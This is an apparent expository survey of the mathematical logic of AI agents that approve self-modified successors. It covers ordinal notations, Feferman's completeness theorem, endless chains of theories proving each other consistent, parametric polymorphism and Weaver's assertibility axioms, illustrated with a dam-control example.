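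To prove this using the programs above, let φ be the sentence that the simulated water level stays below the crest at every time step. Let N be a program that checks the time steps one by one and prints the notation for the next finite ordinal after each successful check. If a check fails, N prints its own code.

If φ is true, N prints notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, so N is a notation for ω. A program that prints only N is then a notation for ω+1, and its theory has the soundness of T_N as an axiom. This theory proves φ by contradiction. If φ were false, some check would fail and N would print its own code, so T_N would have its own soundness as an axiom. By Gödel's second theorem, T_N would then be inconsistent, which contradicts its soundness.

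The derivation uses no facts about water or the simulation, and it goes through in the same way when φ is false. In that case, N is not a notation, and the theory that proves φ is inconsistent. To rely on the proof, a designer first has to know that N is a notation, which amounts to knowing that φ is true.

Turing wrote that his completeness theorem "as usual is of no value". It shows that a proof of Fermat's last theorem exists if Fermat's last theorem is true, but the proof relies on the assumption that a certain formula represents an ordinal, which amounts to assuming the result. He had expected to need large ordinals with simple descriptions, but found "small ordinals expressed in a very complex and artificial way".

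### Feferman's theorem and its bounds

Turing conjectured that the same method would reach every true sentence of arithmetic, however many quantifiers it has. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that this is false if each step adds only local reflection, the sentences □φ → φ, and true if each step adds uniform reflection. His proof is technically difficult and not widely known. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a much simpler one in three steps:

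1. For every arithmetical sentence φ, they construct a computable ordering L that is a well-order exactly when φ is true. A well-order is one with no endless descending sequence.
2. They show that PA proves φ once it has induction along L as an additional axiom schema. This is the rule that a property holds throughout L if it holds at each point whenever it holds at all earlier points.
3. They show that iterating uniform reflection along L, with one further point added at the top, proves induction along L.

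The first step is easiest to see for a Π1 sentence. A program starts an ordering with a single point and checks the numbers in turn. If a check fails, it begins adding a copy of all the fractions in their usual order. A single point is a well-order, but adding the fractions introduces endless descending sequences such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., so the ordering is a well-order exactly when every check succeeds. For more complex sentences, Pakhomov and colleagues repeat a construction that replaces each point with an infinite sequence and makes the resulting ordering easier to compute.

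The third step uses Löb's theorem. Suppose the theory at each position b proves induction up to every point before b. The theory at a later position includes the soundness of the theory at b, so it can accept all these results together, which gives induction up to b. Löb's theorem turns this reasoning into a proof for the whole ordering, even if L is not a well-order. As in Turing's construction, the resulting theory proves φ whether φ is true or false.

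Feferman's argument required ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues show that orderings of type ωⁿ+1 suffice for all true Π2n+1 sentences. The claim that the gate closes after every alarm is Π2, and adding a redundant quantifier makes it Π3, so if it is true, it is provable along an ordering of type ω+1. The bound is sharp in the sense that some true Π2n sentence is not provable along any ordering of type ωⁿ or less. With Kleene's notations, which carry more computable information than an arbitrary ordering, ωⁿ⁺¹+1 suffices for Π2n+1 sentences, and every true arithmetical sentence is provable at some stage below ω^ω.

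Pakhomov and colleagues regard the existence of such a bound as a negative result. Turing had suggested measuring a theorem's depth by the number of reflection steps needed to prove it, but that number measures very little if low ordinals with contrived notations are enough for every truth. It does reflect a theory's strength if one uses only natural notations, such as the standard way of writing ordinals below ε₀ in powers of ω.

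### Recognizing a correct notation

Feferman's theorem also applies to negations, so for any sentence φ about the dam, a designer can mechanically write two programs, one whose theory proves φ and one whose theory proves that φ is false. Only one of the programs describes a well-order. If an agent could tell which one, it would already know whether φ is true. If it guessed wrong, it would adopt an unsound theory and might open a gate because of a false theorem.

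No algorithm can produce a complete list of correct notations for the agent to consult. Suppose a program printed all the notations and nothing else. Since everything it prints is a notation, it would itself be a notation, and it would have to print its own code. Its ordinal would then have to be greater than itself, which is impossible. So any program that prints only notations must leave itself out. The concept of an ordinal notation is indefinitely extensible in this sense, and the philosopher Michael Dummett found the same pattern in Gödel's theorem.

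The agent could limit itself to notations that it can prove correct. ZFC proves many notations correct, including the standard ones for every ordinal mentioned so far, and a designer who accepts the inaccessible cardinal can safely start an agent at any of those levels. But a computer can list all the notations that ZFC proves correct, and therefore all the axioms of the corresponding theories. Together these axioms form a single theory to which Gödel's theorems apply. Turing similarly argued that any method for recognizing which formulas represent ordinals would reduce his whole progression to a single incomplete logic.

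He also proved that, for almost any reasonable way of writing ordinals, a progression misses some truths if its theorems depend only on the ordinal and not on the notation. Allowing only natural notations would exclude the contrived programs, but Walsh notes that nobody has a convincing definition of "natural". Contrived notations can make an ordinal appear either too powerful or too weak. Georg Kreisel showed that, for any reasonable theory, induction along a suitable notation for ω, the smallest infinite ordinal, proves the theory's consistency. Lev Beklemishev showed that every computable ordinal also has notations along which induction does not prove the theory's consistency.

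Turing wanted to separate the mechanical steps of a proof from the steps that need intuition, and to confine intuition to judging whether particular formulas represent ordinals. This was a more modest aim than escaping incompleteness. Program A, which acts only on proofs, cannot make such judgements about formulas.

### Alexander's measure of an agent

The tower runs out of levels because each successor uses a lower one. Alexander proves that something similar happens to any agents that vouch for their successors completely, whatever theories they use. He considers an idealized agent, shut in an empty room and told to spend eternity listing the facts it knows. Everything it lists is true, the list includes all logical consequences of its members, and a computer could generate the list. Alexander defines the agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinal of every program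 the agent knows to be a notation.

Under the main theorem, a parent X has a higher ordinal measure than its child Y if X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, gives an informal version of the proof. From Y's code, X can write a program P that prints every program Y would ever list as a notation. X knows that P prints only notations because it knows that Y is truthful. X also knows that any program that prints only notations is itself a notation, so it knows that P is one. P's ordinal is the least one greater than the ordinals of all the notations Y knows, which is Y's measure. X's measure must be greater than the ordinal of any notation it knows, including P, so it is greater than Y's.

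The theorem holds even if Y is far too fast for X to simulate, because X never has to run P. It also holds if the child is chosen at random from a known list, because X would have to know that every candidate on the list is truthful.

Since a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, no infinite chain of such agents exists in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next. The theorem also implies that an agent cannot know both about an exact copy of itself, since its ordinal would have to exceed itself. The formal proof uses no self-referential sentence, and its language lacks symbols even for addition and multiplication. Designers therefore cannot avoid the limit by finding a cleverer series of theories while keeping trust unrestricted. Infinite chains are possible when each theory proves the next truthful only for a restricted class of sentences, which excludes claims that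 a program is a notation.

### Whether this counts against an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones, and so on. Alexander argues that the theorem is evidence against such an explosion. A machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code. If its goal is a highly intelligent machine, it will design the new machine not to believe mathematical falsehoods, and so will know that the new machine is truthful. The theorem then implies that the new machine has a lower ordinal than its designer. Alexander concludes that an explosion is at least not inevitable, and adds that readers who reject the ordinal as a measure of intelligence must still accept that the chain of machines ends.

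Alexander defends the measure by arguing that naming ever larger ordinals takes creativity, pattern-matching and the ability to generalize. That is plausible for a person who invents notations one by one, but the definition credits an agent with everything that follows from what it knows, however long the deduction takes. If T₁ is sound, a short program that lists its theorems has a higher ordinal than a brilliant mathematician who works only from ZFC. Making the mathematician a million times faster would not change the mathematician's ordinal. The measure is of proof-theoretic strength, and Alexander grants in the later paper that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for it. He also accepts that a child may be faster than its parent and better at solving problems, which are the abilities that people who expect an intelligence explosion have in mind.

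The chain must end, but this does not help much either, because a chain that starts at ω can have any finite length. The theorem is therefore compatible with a billion generations, each more capable in practice than the last. An intelligence explosion would need only finitely many generations to transform the world. Alexander compares such chains to the hydra game of Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris, in which a many-headed monster grows new heads as the player cuts them off but always dies in the end.

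The child can also learn after its parent has built it. Alexander replies that the child has made only finitely many observations by any given moment, so one could give them to the parent before comparing the two. But this compares the child with a better-informed parent than the one that built it. If a mathematician teaches the child a new axiom, the child may surpass the parent as it was when it wrote the child's code.

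Alexander describes another exception, in which two machines each write half of a child's program and keep their half secret from the other. If they trust each other, both may know that the child is truthful, but neither knows its code, so the theorem does not apply. He likens this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which says that no line of organisms can reproduce forever unless its members occasionally have two parents. But if a single earlier machine built both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child's ordinal would still be lower than that machine's.

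The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a builder knows its child to be truthful. A builder can try to make its child truthful without knowing whether it has succeeded. An agent that reasons in T₇ can write a program that lists the theorems of T₈, using only a few more lines of code than it would need to list those of T₇. If the tower is sound, this child is truthful and has a higher ordinal than its parent. The parent knows the child's code but cannot prove that the child is truthful. A parent that acts only on proofs will therefore not hand over the gates, but one that accepts other grounds for confidence can.

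## Endless chains in which each theory vouches for the next

An agent that moves down the tower runs out of levels because the tower has a bottom. It would not run out if the theories went on forever, with T(0) proving that T(1) is reliable, T(1) proving that T(2) is reliable, and so on. (The numbers now rise from parent to successor.)

Gödel's second theorem rules out a circle of consistent theories in which each proves the consistency of the next. Suppose T(0) proves that T(1) is consistent, T(1) proves that T(2) is consistent, and T(2) proves that T(0) is consistent. T(0) can prove that T(1) proves the consistency of T(2). That consistency statement is a Π1 sentence, and Π1 theorems of a consistent theory are true, so T(0) also proves that T(2) is consistent. By the same reasoning, T(0) proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem.

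This argument does not apply to an endless chain, because the chain never returns to its starting point. Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list the theories of such a chain. Łełyk and Walsh report that Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay found that a program can, even if every theorem of every theory has to be true. How useful a chain is to an agent depends on how much each theory proves about the next.

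### Proving full soundness at the price of false theorems

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a chain in which each theory proves the next one sound for every formula. The simplest attempt defines S(n) as PA together with every sentence of the form

For every number k: □ₙ₊₁φ(k) → φ(k)

where □ₙ₊₁ stands for provability in S(n+1). This looks circular, because S(0) refers to S(1), which refers to S(2), and the definition never reaches a starting point. Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, presents Will Sawin's proof that such a definition still determines exactly one sequence of theories. The diagonal lemma shows that a sequence exists, because it can supply the provability predicates for all the theories at once.

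Löb's theorem shows that only one sequence satisfies the definition, up to having the same theorems at each n. Let U and V be two sequences that PA proves to satisfy the definition, and let E be the sentence "for every n, U(n) and V(n) have the same theorems". Reason in PA and assume □E, the statement that PA proves E. Each U(n) contains PA, so it also proves E. Provability in U(n+1) and provability in V(n+1) are therefore interchangeable inside U(n), so U(n) proves every axiom of V(n). The same argument with U and V exchanged shows that V(n) proves every axiom of U(n), which gives E. PA therefore proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E.

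The simple attempt fails because the only sequence that satisfies its definition is one in which every theory is inconsistent. To see that such a sequence satisfies it, suppose that every S(n) is inconsistent. Then S(n+1) proves 0 = 1, and S(n) has the axiom "if S(n+1) proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so S(n) is inconsistent, as supposed.

The remedy is to attach a condition to the axioms. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a ZFC-proof of a contradiction", and let S(n) now consist of PA and every sentence of the form

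ψ(n) → (for every number k: □ₙ₊₁φ(k) → φ(k))

If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for any particular n by checking that number, so S(n) still proves every instance of uniform reflection for S(n+1). The theories S(n) are also consistent if ZFC is, by an argument given below for a similar chain. Albert Visser had published a chain built on the same idea in 1988.

But the theories S(n) prove falsehoods, including that ZFC is inconsistent. Let C be the sentence "for every n, S(n) proves that ZFC is inconsistent". Reasoning in PA, suppose □C, meaning that PA proves C. Each S(n) contains PA, so it also proves C, and therefore proves that S(n+1) proves ZFC inconsistent. If ψ(n) holds, this and the axioms of S(n) imply that ZFC is inconsistent. If ψ(n) fails, S(n) proves the same thing using n as a witness. PA therefore proves □C → C, and hence C by Löb's theorem.

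"ZFC is inconsistent" is a Σ1 sentence, so these theories are not 1-consistent. An agent reasoning in S(0) could therefore prove that a gate will close when it never does. The agent with the button could also justify waiting at every step, since each theory proves that the next one's theorems about pressing are true. The agents can keep approving successors for any goal, but only their Π1 conclusions are sure to be true.

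### Fallenstein and Christiano's repair

Christiano and Fallenstein gave up full soundness and asked each theory to prove only that the next is consistent. Writing Con(T) for "T is consistent", Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines

T(n) = PA + [ψ(n) → Con(T(n+1))]

PA can again verify ψ(n) for each particular n, so T(n) proves Con(T(n+1)). The proof that the theories are consistent runs as follows:

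1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a ZFC-proof of a contradiction, so that ψ(n) is false.
2. PA can verify that ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of T(n) adds nothing, and T(n) has the same theorems as PA.
3. ψ holds for every smaller number. So T(n−1) amounts to PA + Con(PA), T(n−2) amounts to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on up to T(0).
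4. ZFC proves that every theory built from PA in this way is consistent, so T(0) is consistent.
5. ZFC has now proved that if ZFC is inconsistent, then T(0) is consistent. Equivalently, it has proved that if T(0) is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.
6. Now leave ZFC, and suppose that T(0) really is inconsistent. ZFC can check the contradiction, so by step 5 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T(0) is too.
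7. If T(n+1) were inconsistent, T(n) would prove this by checking the contradiction. It also proves Con(T(n+1)), so it would be inconsistent as well. Since T(0) is consistent, so are T(1), T(2) and all the rest.

The argument works because ZFC cannot rule out that the chain has a bottom at the first contradiction in ZFC. A chain with a bottom is an ordinary finite tower, which ZFC can prove consistent. If ZFC is consistent, the chain has no bottom. The same seven steps work for the theories S(n), with uniform reflection in place of consistency.

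In this chain, unlike the other, every theorem of T(n) is true. Its only axiom beyond PA is that T(n+1) is consistent if ψ(n) holds, and this axiom is true because T(n+1) is consistent. The designer does not need to assume that ZFC is consistent. Fallenstein remarks that ψ(n) could instead be the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T(0). The designer then needs to believe only that PA, PA + Con(PA) and the later theories in that series are consistent, which anyone who thinks PA is sound already believes.

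This note and Stiennon's came out of a workshop in December 2013. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* says the write-ups were done in "quick and somewhat dirty form", but both proofs are short enough to check by hand.

### Which goals the chain supports

Since consistency is equivalent to soundness for Π1 sentences, T(n) proves that every Π1 theorem of T(n+1) is true. To approve a successor with goal G, an agent in T(n) needs

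For every b: □ₙ₊₁(b → G) → (b → G)

where b says that the successor takes a certain action. If a finite calculation can settle whether b is true and G is Π1, then b → G is Π1 as well, and T(n) proves the whole statement. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world", on the assumption that the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation can happen before any given time. At the dam, the goal could be that the simulated water level stays below the crest at every time step. An agent with this goal can approve a successor, which can approve another, without a limit set in advance.

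The chain gives no comparable guarantee for "the gate closes after every alarm", which is Π2. To guarantee that every Π2 theorem of its successor is true, T(n) would have to prove that T(n+1) is 1-consistent. Since T(n+1) contains PA, T(n) would then prove that PA is 1-consistent, meaning that PA is consistent with every true Π1 sentence. The extra axiom of T(n) is a Π1 sentence that T(n) proves, so T(n) would prove that PA is consistent with that axiom. But PA with that axiom is T(n), which cannot prove its own consistency.

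### How much strength the successors lose

T(n) proves everything that T(n+1) proves, because the extra axiom of T(n+1) is a Π1 theorem of T(n+1), and T(n) proves that all such theorems are true. T(n) also proves Con(T(n+1)), which T(n+1) cannot prove. So each successor is strictly weaker than its parent, as in the tower.

Fallenstein argues that the loss eventually stops mattering by one common measure, the proof-theoretic ordinal, which roughly reflects how far a theory can prove that induction works. The ordinals cannot increase along the chain, and no sequence of ordinals decreases forever, so they are all equal from some point on. An agent that starts beyond that point can have any number of successors with the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that every T(n) has the same ordinal as PA but had not checked this.

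This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the ordinal does not distinguish PA from PA + Con(PA), and the theorems that successors lose include Π1 sentences, the kind that expresses the agent's goal. A later agent may fail to prove an action safe that its ancestor could prove safe. But the loss is limited, because every theory in the chain proves the consistency of a theory that contains PA, and so proves Con(PA). Each therefore also proves Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on through all the finite stages.

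An agent using T(0) cannot prove that a successor using T(0) is consistent, but it can prove this for a successor using T(1). The agent therefore gives up some theorems at each rewrite so that it can approve its successor, even though keeping T(0) might be best if T(0) proves the most.

### No agent can prove that the approvals will continue

For each particular n, PA proves that T(n) proves Con(T(n+1)), but PA does not prove that this holds for every n. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed that PA cannot prove this general statement for any chain of consistent extensions of PA that a program can list.

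The result also follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proved the general statement that each T(n) proves T(n+1) consistent, and let D be the sentence "every T(n) is inconsistent". Within PA, assume □D. Each T(n) then proves that T(n+1) is inconsistent. By the general statement, it also proves that T(n+1) is consistent, so every T(n) is inconsistent, which is D. PA therefore proves □D → D, so by Löb's theorem it proves D, which is false.

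In Fallenstein and Christiano's chain, even T(0) does not prove the general statement. If ZFC had a contradiction, the chain would reach a theory equivalent to PA, and a consistent PA cannot prove the consistency of any theory that contains it. Since T(0) proves Con(PA), it could prove that ZFC is consistent if it also proved the general statement. By step 5, ZFC could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

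An agent in T(0) can therefore prove that its line of successors can continue for a million rewrites, or any other specific number, but it cannot prove that the line will never get stuck. A designer who assumes that ZFC is consistent can prove from outside that it never will. Each individual handover still works, because approving one successor requires only Con(T(n+1)) for one value of n. But an agent whose goal included the endless survival of its line could not prove that it would meet that goal.

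Walsh (2020) observes in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis* that logicians have built all the known endless chains from artificial theories, using self-reference and similar tricks, and that the theories that arise in ordinary mathematics appear never to form such a chain. For an agent, this artificiality is only an aesthetic flaw, because an odd axiom does no harm if it is true.

### Chains of 2-consistent theories

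An agent with more complicated goals would need each theory to prove more than the consistency of the next. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, found that this becomes impossible at 2-consistency. No program can list an endless chain in which the first theory is 2-consistent and each theory proves the 2-consistency of the next.

Their proof uses a weak theory called elementary arithmetic (EA), which has addition, multiplication, exponentiation and a limited form of induction. Let DS be the sentence "some program lists such a chain". Pakhomov and Walsh show that EA + DS proves its own consistency:

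- Reason in EA + DS, take a chain of this kind, and remove its first theory, T(0). The remaining theories still form a chain in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. This fact has the form "for every n, there is a proof", so it is a true Π2 sentence.
- T(0) is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with every true Π2 sentence, including this one.
- T(0) also proves that T(1), the first theory of the shortened chain, is 2-consistent. So T(0) together with the Π2 sentence proves DS.
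- This combined theory is consistent and contains EA, so EA + DS is consistent.

EA + DS is then inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Since EA is sound, DS is false. The argument requires 2-consistency because a theory that is only 1-consistent may be inconsistent with a true Π2 sentence.

The theorem shows that any chain like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's must prove falsehoods. Uniform reflection for the next theory includes that theory's 2-consistency, so if a program can list the chain, the first theory cannot be 2-consistent and therefore cannot be sound.

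2-consistency is the same as soundness for Π3 sentences, such as "for every gate there is a time after which it never jams again". Suppose each agent in an endless line computes its successor's program from its own, so that a program can list their theories. If the first agent's theory is 2-consistent, then not every agent can prove that all of its successor's Π3 theorems are true. This does not rule out success with individual Π3 goals, because an agent might be able to prove its successor reliable about one goal without proving it reliable about all Π3 sentences.

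### A chain for 1-consistency, and the button

Pakhomov and Walsh also show that their result is the best possible, by constructing a computable chain of 1-consistent theories in which each proves the 1-consistency of the next. The construction uses IΣ2, the part of PA in which induction applies only to Σ2 formulas. The nth theory is EA together with the sentence φ(n):

Some number p codes an IΣ2-proof of a false Σ1 sentence, and EA remains 1-consistent after we add its 1-consistency as an axiom and repeat this p − n times.

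Every φ(n) is false, because IΣ2 proves no false Σ1 sentences. But for each particular number, EA can verify that it is not such a p, so EA + φ(n) proves that p exceeds 10, a million, and so on. In these theories p behaves like an infinitely large number, from which one can repeatedly subtract 1 without reaching 0. Each subtraction uses up one of the repetitions, which lets EA + φ(n) prove that EA + φ(n+1) is 1-consistent.

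IΣ2 stays 1-consistent when we add the axiom "IΣ2 is not 1-consistent", just as PA stays consistent when we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". The enlarged theory proves every φ(n), so each EA + φ(n) is also 1-consistent, and all its Π2 theorems are true.

This chain appears to support goals such as "the gate closes after every alarm". To test this with the button example, suppose that every agent in the line waited because its own theory proved that the button would be pressed anyway. The first theory would then have proved a false Σ1 sentence, which a 1-consistent theory cannot do. So some agent must fail to find such a proof, and it presses the button.

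The paradox therefore does not return, but only because the agents stop approving delay. Each theory still proves that the next one is 1-consistent. The agents may stop partly because the proofs are long. Before EA + φ(n) can prove anything about its successor, it has to show that p exceeds n. Pakhomov and Walsh do this by going through every IΣ2-proof with a code up to n and reproving each Σ1 conclusion in EA, which can require finding an enormous number that makes the conclusion true. An agent with limited time may not finish the search.

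The theorem is about theories, not agents. It remains open whether agents using this chain could keep approving useful rewrites while pursuing a goal about what eventually happens. A designer would also have to install an axiom known to be false and make sure the agents act only on conclusions simple enough that the false axiom cannot make them wrong.

### Chains that no program can list

Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem may not apply to a line of agents that learn from the world, because the sequence of their theories need not be computable. Antonio Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether an endless chain for 2-consistency could exist if we allow sequences that a program could compute only with an oracle, such as one that answers whether any given program halts.

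In December 2025, Łełyk and Walsh showed that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence. The formula may state directly which sentences are axioms of the nth theory, or it may give the code of a program that lists them. If it gives a program, there are again two ways for a theory to prove the next one 2-consistent. It can prove this of whatever program the formula assigns to the next place, or of one particular program, named by its code. For 2-consistency, their results are these:

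| What the formula gives | What each theory proves 2-consistent | Chain exists | No chain exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The axioms | The theory with the axioms given for the next place | For some Π1 formula | For any Σ1 formula |
| A program | The theory of whatever program the formula assigns to the next place | For some Π2 formula | For any Σ2 formula |
| A program | The theory of one particular program | No example given | For any Σ2 formula, if each theory proves that the formula assigns a program to the next place |

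An oracle for the halting problem can decide any Π1 formula, so the answer to Montalbán and Shavrukov's question is yes if the formula gives the axioms. A Σ2 formula can describe any sequence computable with this oracle, so the answer is no if the formula gives programs, provided each theory proves that there is a next program.

The chains that do exist use a more demanding version of the condition ψ(n). For 2-consistency, the nth theory includes the claim that the next is 2-consistent only if a certain stronger theory has proved no false Σ2 sentence by step n. The stronger theory is sound, so the condition always holds. But checking it requires deciding whether Σ2 sentences are true, which no program can do in general.

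The last row of the table best matches an agent that reads its successor's code, because program A has to approve the particular program B. The first row helps little, because A might prove that the theory described by a formula is 2-consistent, but to approve B it would also need to prove that B uses exactly the axioms the formula describes. So even agents with answers to every halting question could not form an endless line in which every theory is 2-consistent and each agent proves both that its successor exists and that the successor's particular program is 2-consistent.

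Still stronger forms of trust allow no endless chain, however complicated its description. A Π11 sentence states that every set of numbers has some property that arithmetic can express. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that in any endless sequence of theories that are sound for Π11 sentences and contain ACA₀, a standard theory of numbers and sets, some theory fails to prove that the next is sound for Π11 sentences. In *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis*, Walsh (2021) extends this to some theories whose axioms no program can list, using a somewhat stronger base theory and no self-referential sentence. The claim that a program is an ordinal notation is Π11, and Alexander's agents, whose chains also end, accept all such claims from their successors.

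## Keeping one theory and changing what must be proved

In the endless chains, each successor uses a different theory from its parent and can prove less. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for a way for every agent in the line to use the same theory. Löb's theorem stops an agent from concluding φ merely because its own theory proves φ, but the agent may still be able to conclude a slightly weaker sentence. If its rule for acting requires only that sentence, it can approve a successor that shares its theory. However, the sentence may be too weak to be a good reason for acting.

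### A theory with an unspecified number

Fallenstein tried the idea on a game in the 2012 forum post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. In each round, a program sees another program's code and can take its winnings, destroy itself and lose everything, or double its score and let the other program decide next. An opponent picks the programs and tries to make one destroy itself, so a good player must hand over only to programs that will never destroy themselves or start a chain of handovers that ends in self-destruction.

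A tower of theories lets the player double its score a fixed number of times. The proofs at each level look much alike, so Fallenstein replaced the level number with a symbol κ whose value the axioms leave open. The name "parametric polymorphism" comes from programming, where a single piece of code can work for many types of data. (Fallenstein later used a related device, model polymorphism, in work on a theorem prover.)

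In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's version, T_κ consists of PA, the new symbol κ, and for every formula φ(x), which may mention κ, the axiom

If κ > 0, then for every number k: □φ(k) → φ(k)[κ−1]

Here □ stands for provability in T_κ itself, and φ(k)[κ−1] is φ(k) with κ replaced by κ−1. If κ is not 0 and T_κ proves something about κ, an agent may conclude the same thing about κ−1.

Every theorem of T_κ is true whichever number κ stands for. *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, Fallenstein's second post on the subject, argues this by induction. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no content. Suppose all theorems are true when κ is n, and let κ be n+1. If T_κ proves φ(k), then φ(k) is true when κ is n. Since n is now κ−1, φ(k)[κ−1] is true, as the axiom requires.

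Löb's theorem is not a problem for T_κ because T_κ cannot prove that κ > 0. Setting φ = ⊥ in the axiom gives "if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent", so if T_κ could prove κ > 0, it could prove its own consistency. T_κ cannot prove an upper limit such as κ < 100 either, because that theorem would be false when κ is 100.

### From κ to κ − 1

At the dam, suppose that A acts at time t only after finding a T_κ-proof that its action will keep the water below the crest up to time t + κ. B will act one step later under the same rule, so it needs a proof of safety up to time t + 1 + κ. To approve the handover, A reasons in T_κ and considers two cases:

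- If κ = 0, A has to show only that the water is below the crest up to the present time t, which it can check.
- If κ > 0, A knows that B will take an action only if T_κ proves that the action keeps the water below the crest up to t + 1 + κ. By the axiom, the same is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. B's action therefore keeps the water below the crest up to t + 1 + (κ − 1), which is t + κ.

A has now proved what its rule requires. This again leaves out the harmless case in which B does nothing. The argument needs the variable k in the axiom because A does not know which action B will take. The axioms in Fallenstein's second post had no such variable, and at the end of the post Fallenstein finds that the argument cannot proceed for this reason.

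The change from κ to κ−1 happens only when A interprets B's theorems. B reasons in T_κ, with the same axioms as A, and can use the same argument to approve its own successor. Unlike an agent in a tower, an agent in T_κ is in the same position after any number of handovers as at the start.

A designer reasoning from outside can conclude that the water never passes the crest, although A itself proved safety only up to t + κ. The theorem A acted on is true for every value of κ. Setting κ to 10 shows that the water stays below the crest for ten steps, and larger values cover any later time.

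This rule also makes the agent press the button if its goal is to press it within κ steps. A proof that waiting is acceptable would have to cover κ = 0, when only pressing now meets the deadline. If the goal is to press the button eventually, with no mention of κ, then κ = 0 gives the agent no information about its successor, and the argument for approving one fails. Parametric polymorphism avoids the procrastination paradox, but only by limiting agents to goals with a horizon.

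In a transfinite variant, κ is an ordinal, so an agent starting at ω could wait before choosing a finite deadline, as in the transfinite tower. The handover is harder to justify because ω has no immediate predecessor to serve as κ−1, and at least one attempt at such a system failed at this step.

### What κ stands for

*Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Soares's summary of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, calls the construction a technical victory but objects that it is unclear what κ represents to the agent, or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe T_κ.

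Suppose κ is a particular number, such as a million. A then doesn't care about anything that happens more than a million steps from now. B acts one step later, so it also cares about one step beyond the last one A cares about. Their goals differ slightly, and so do the goals of every later agent and its successor. The designer could also have used an ordinary tower with a million levels.

The designer, reasoning from outside, reads each theorem about κ as a claim about every number, but the agent cannot. T_κ proves "if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent". Read as a claim about every number, this includes "if 1 > 0, then T_κ is consistent", which implies that T_κ is consistent, and T_κ cannot prove that. No agent in the line can therefore use the designer's reason for trusting the whole line.

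For goals such as keeping the water below the crest, the weaker licence is still enough. The designer needs to believe only that PA is sound to conclude that every approved action is safe at all later times. However, the new axioms do not make the agents mathematically stronger. PA also proves any of their theorems that does not mention κ, because such a theorem must already hold when κ = 0, where the new axioms have no content.

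### Four ways to know enough and still be unable to act

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* takes a different approach. Weaver considers a machine M that reasons in a theory S and may perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence φ. In four situations, M seems to have good reason to act but its rule does not allow it to:

- Naturalistic trust: M builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved φ. M has learned □φ, not φ. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows how the check will turn out.
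- Reflective trust: M proves that a proof of φ exists, and may even have a program that would write it out, but the proof is too long to write.
- Reflectively coherent trust: φ says that every number has a certain property. M has proved that, for each number n, S proves that n has the property. It still cannot conclude φ.
- Disjunctive trust: M proves "φ or □φ". Either half would seem to justify acting, but M has proved neither one.

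Choosing a better S does not remove the third problem. Let the property of g be that g does not code an S-proof of 0 = 1. S can prove that every number provably has this property. If g does not code such a proof, a finite calculation shows this. If g does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including that g has the property. If S could then prove that every number has the property, it would prove its own consistency.

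A designer could solve the first two problems by letting M act on □φ as well as on φ. This does not help with the third, where M has a claim about each separate number instead of □φ, or with the fourth, where it has only the disjunction. M also cannot ignore provability predicates. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves" from both halves of that statement leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

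### Sentences that one may assert

Weaver therefore adds a predicate for being assertible. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. In mathematics, such a justification is a proof in the sense of a conclusive argument, which need not be a derivation in any particular formal system. Write ■φ for "φ is assertible", and keep □φ for "φ has a proof in the theory". The axioms are these:

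1. ■(φ or ψ) ↔ (■φ or ■ψ)
2. ■(φ and ψ) ↔ (■φ and ■ψ)
3. If ■φ(n) for some number n, then ■(for some n, φ(n))
4. ■(for every n, φ(n)) ↔ for every n, ■φ(n)
5. ■(φ → ψ) → (■φ → ■ψ)
6. φ → ■φ, for every formula φ

Weaver calls axiom 6 "capture". Its justification is that anyone who has a proof must be able to recognize it as one, so a proof of φ also shows that φ is assertible.

The converse, ■φ → φ, is missing. Adopting it as a general axiom would mean vouching for all proofs, including those that use the axiom itself. Weaver regards this as circular, even though the axiom seems harmless, since one ought to be able to assert whatever is assertible.

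A version of the liar paradox shows that the circularity leads to a contradiction. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then by capture it is assertible, which contradicts L. So the system proves ¬L. If ■L → L were an axiom, the system could conclude from ¬L that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L. It would then have proved both L and ¬L. Without the axiom, the argument stops at ¬L.

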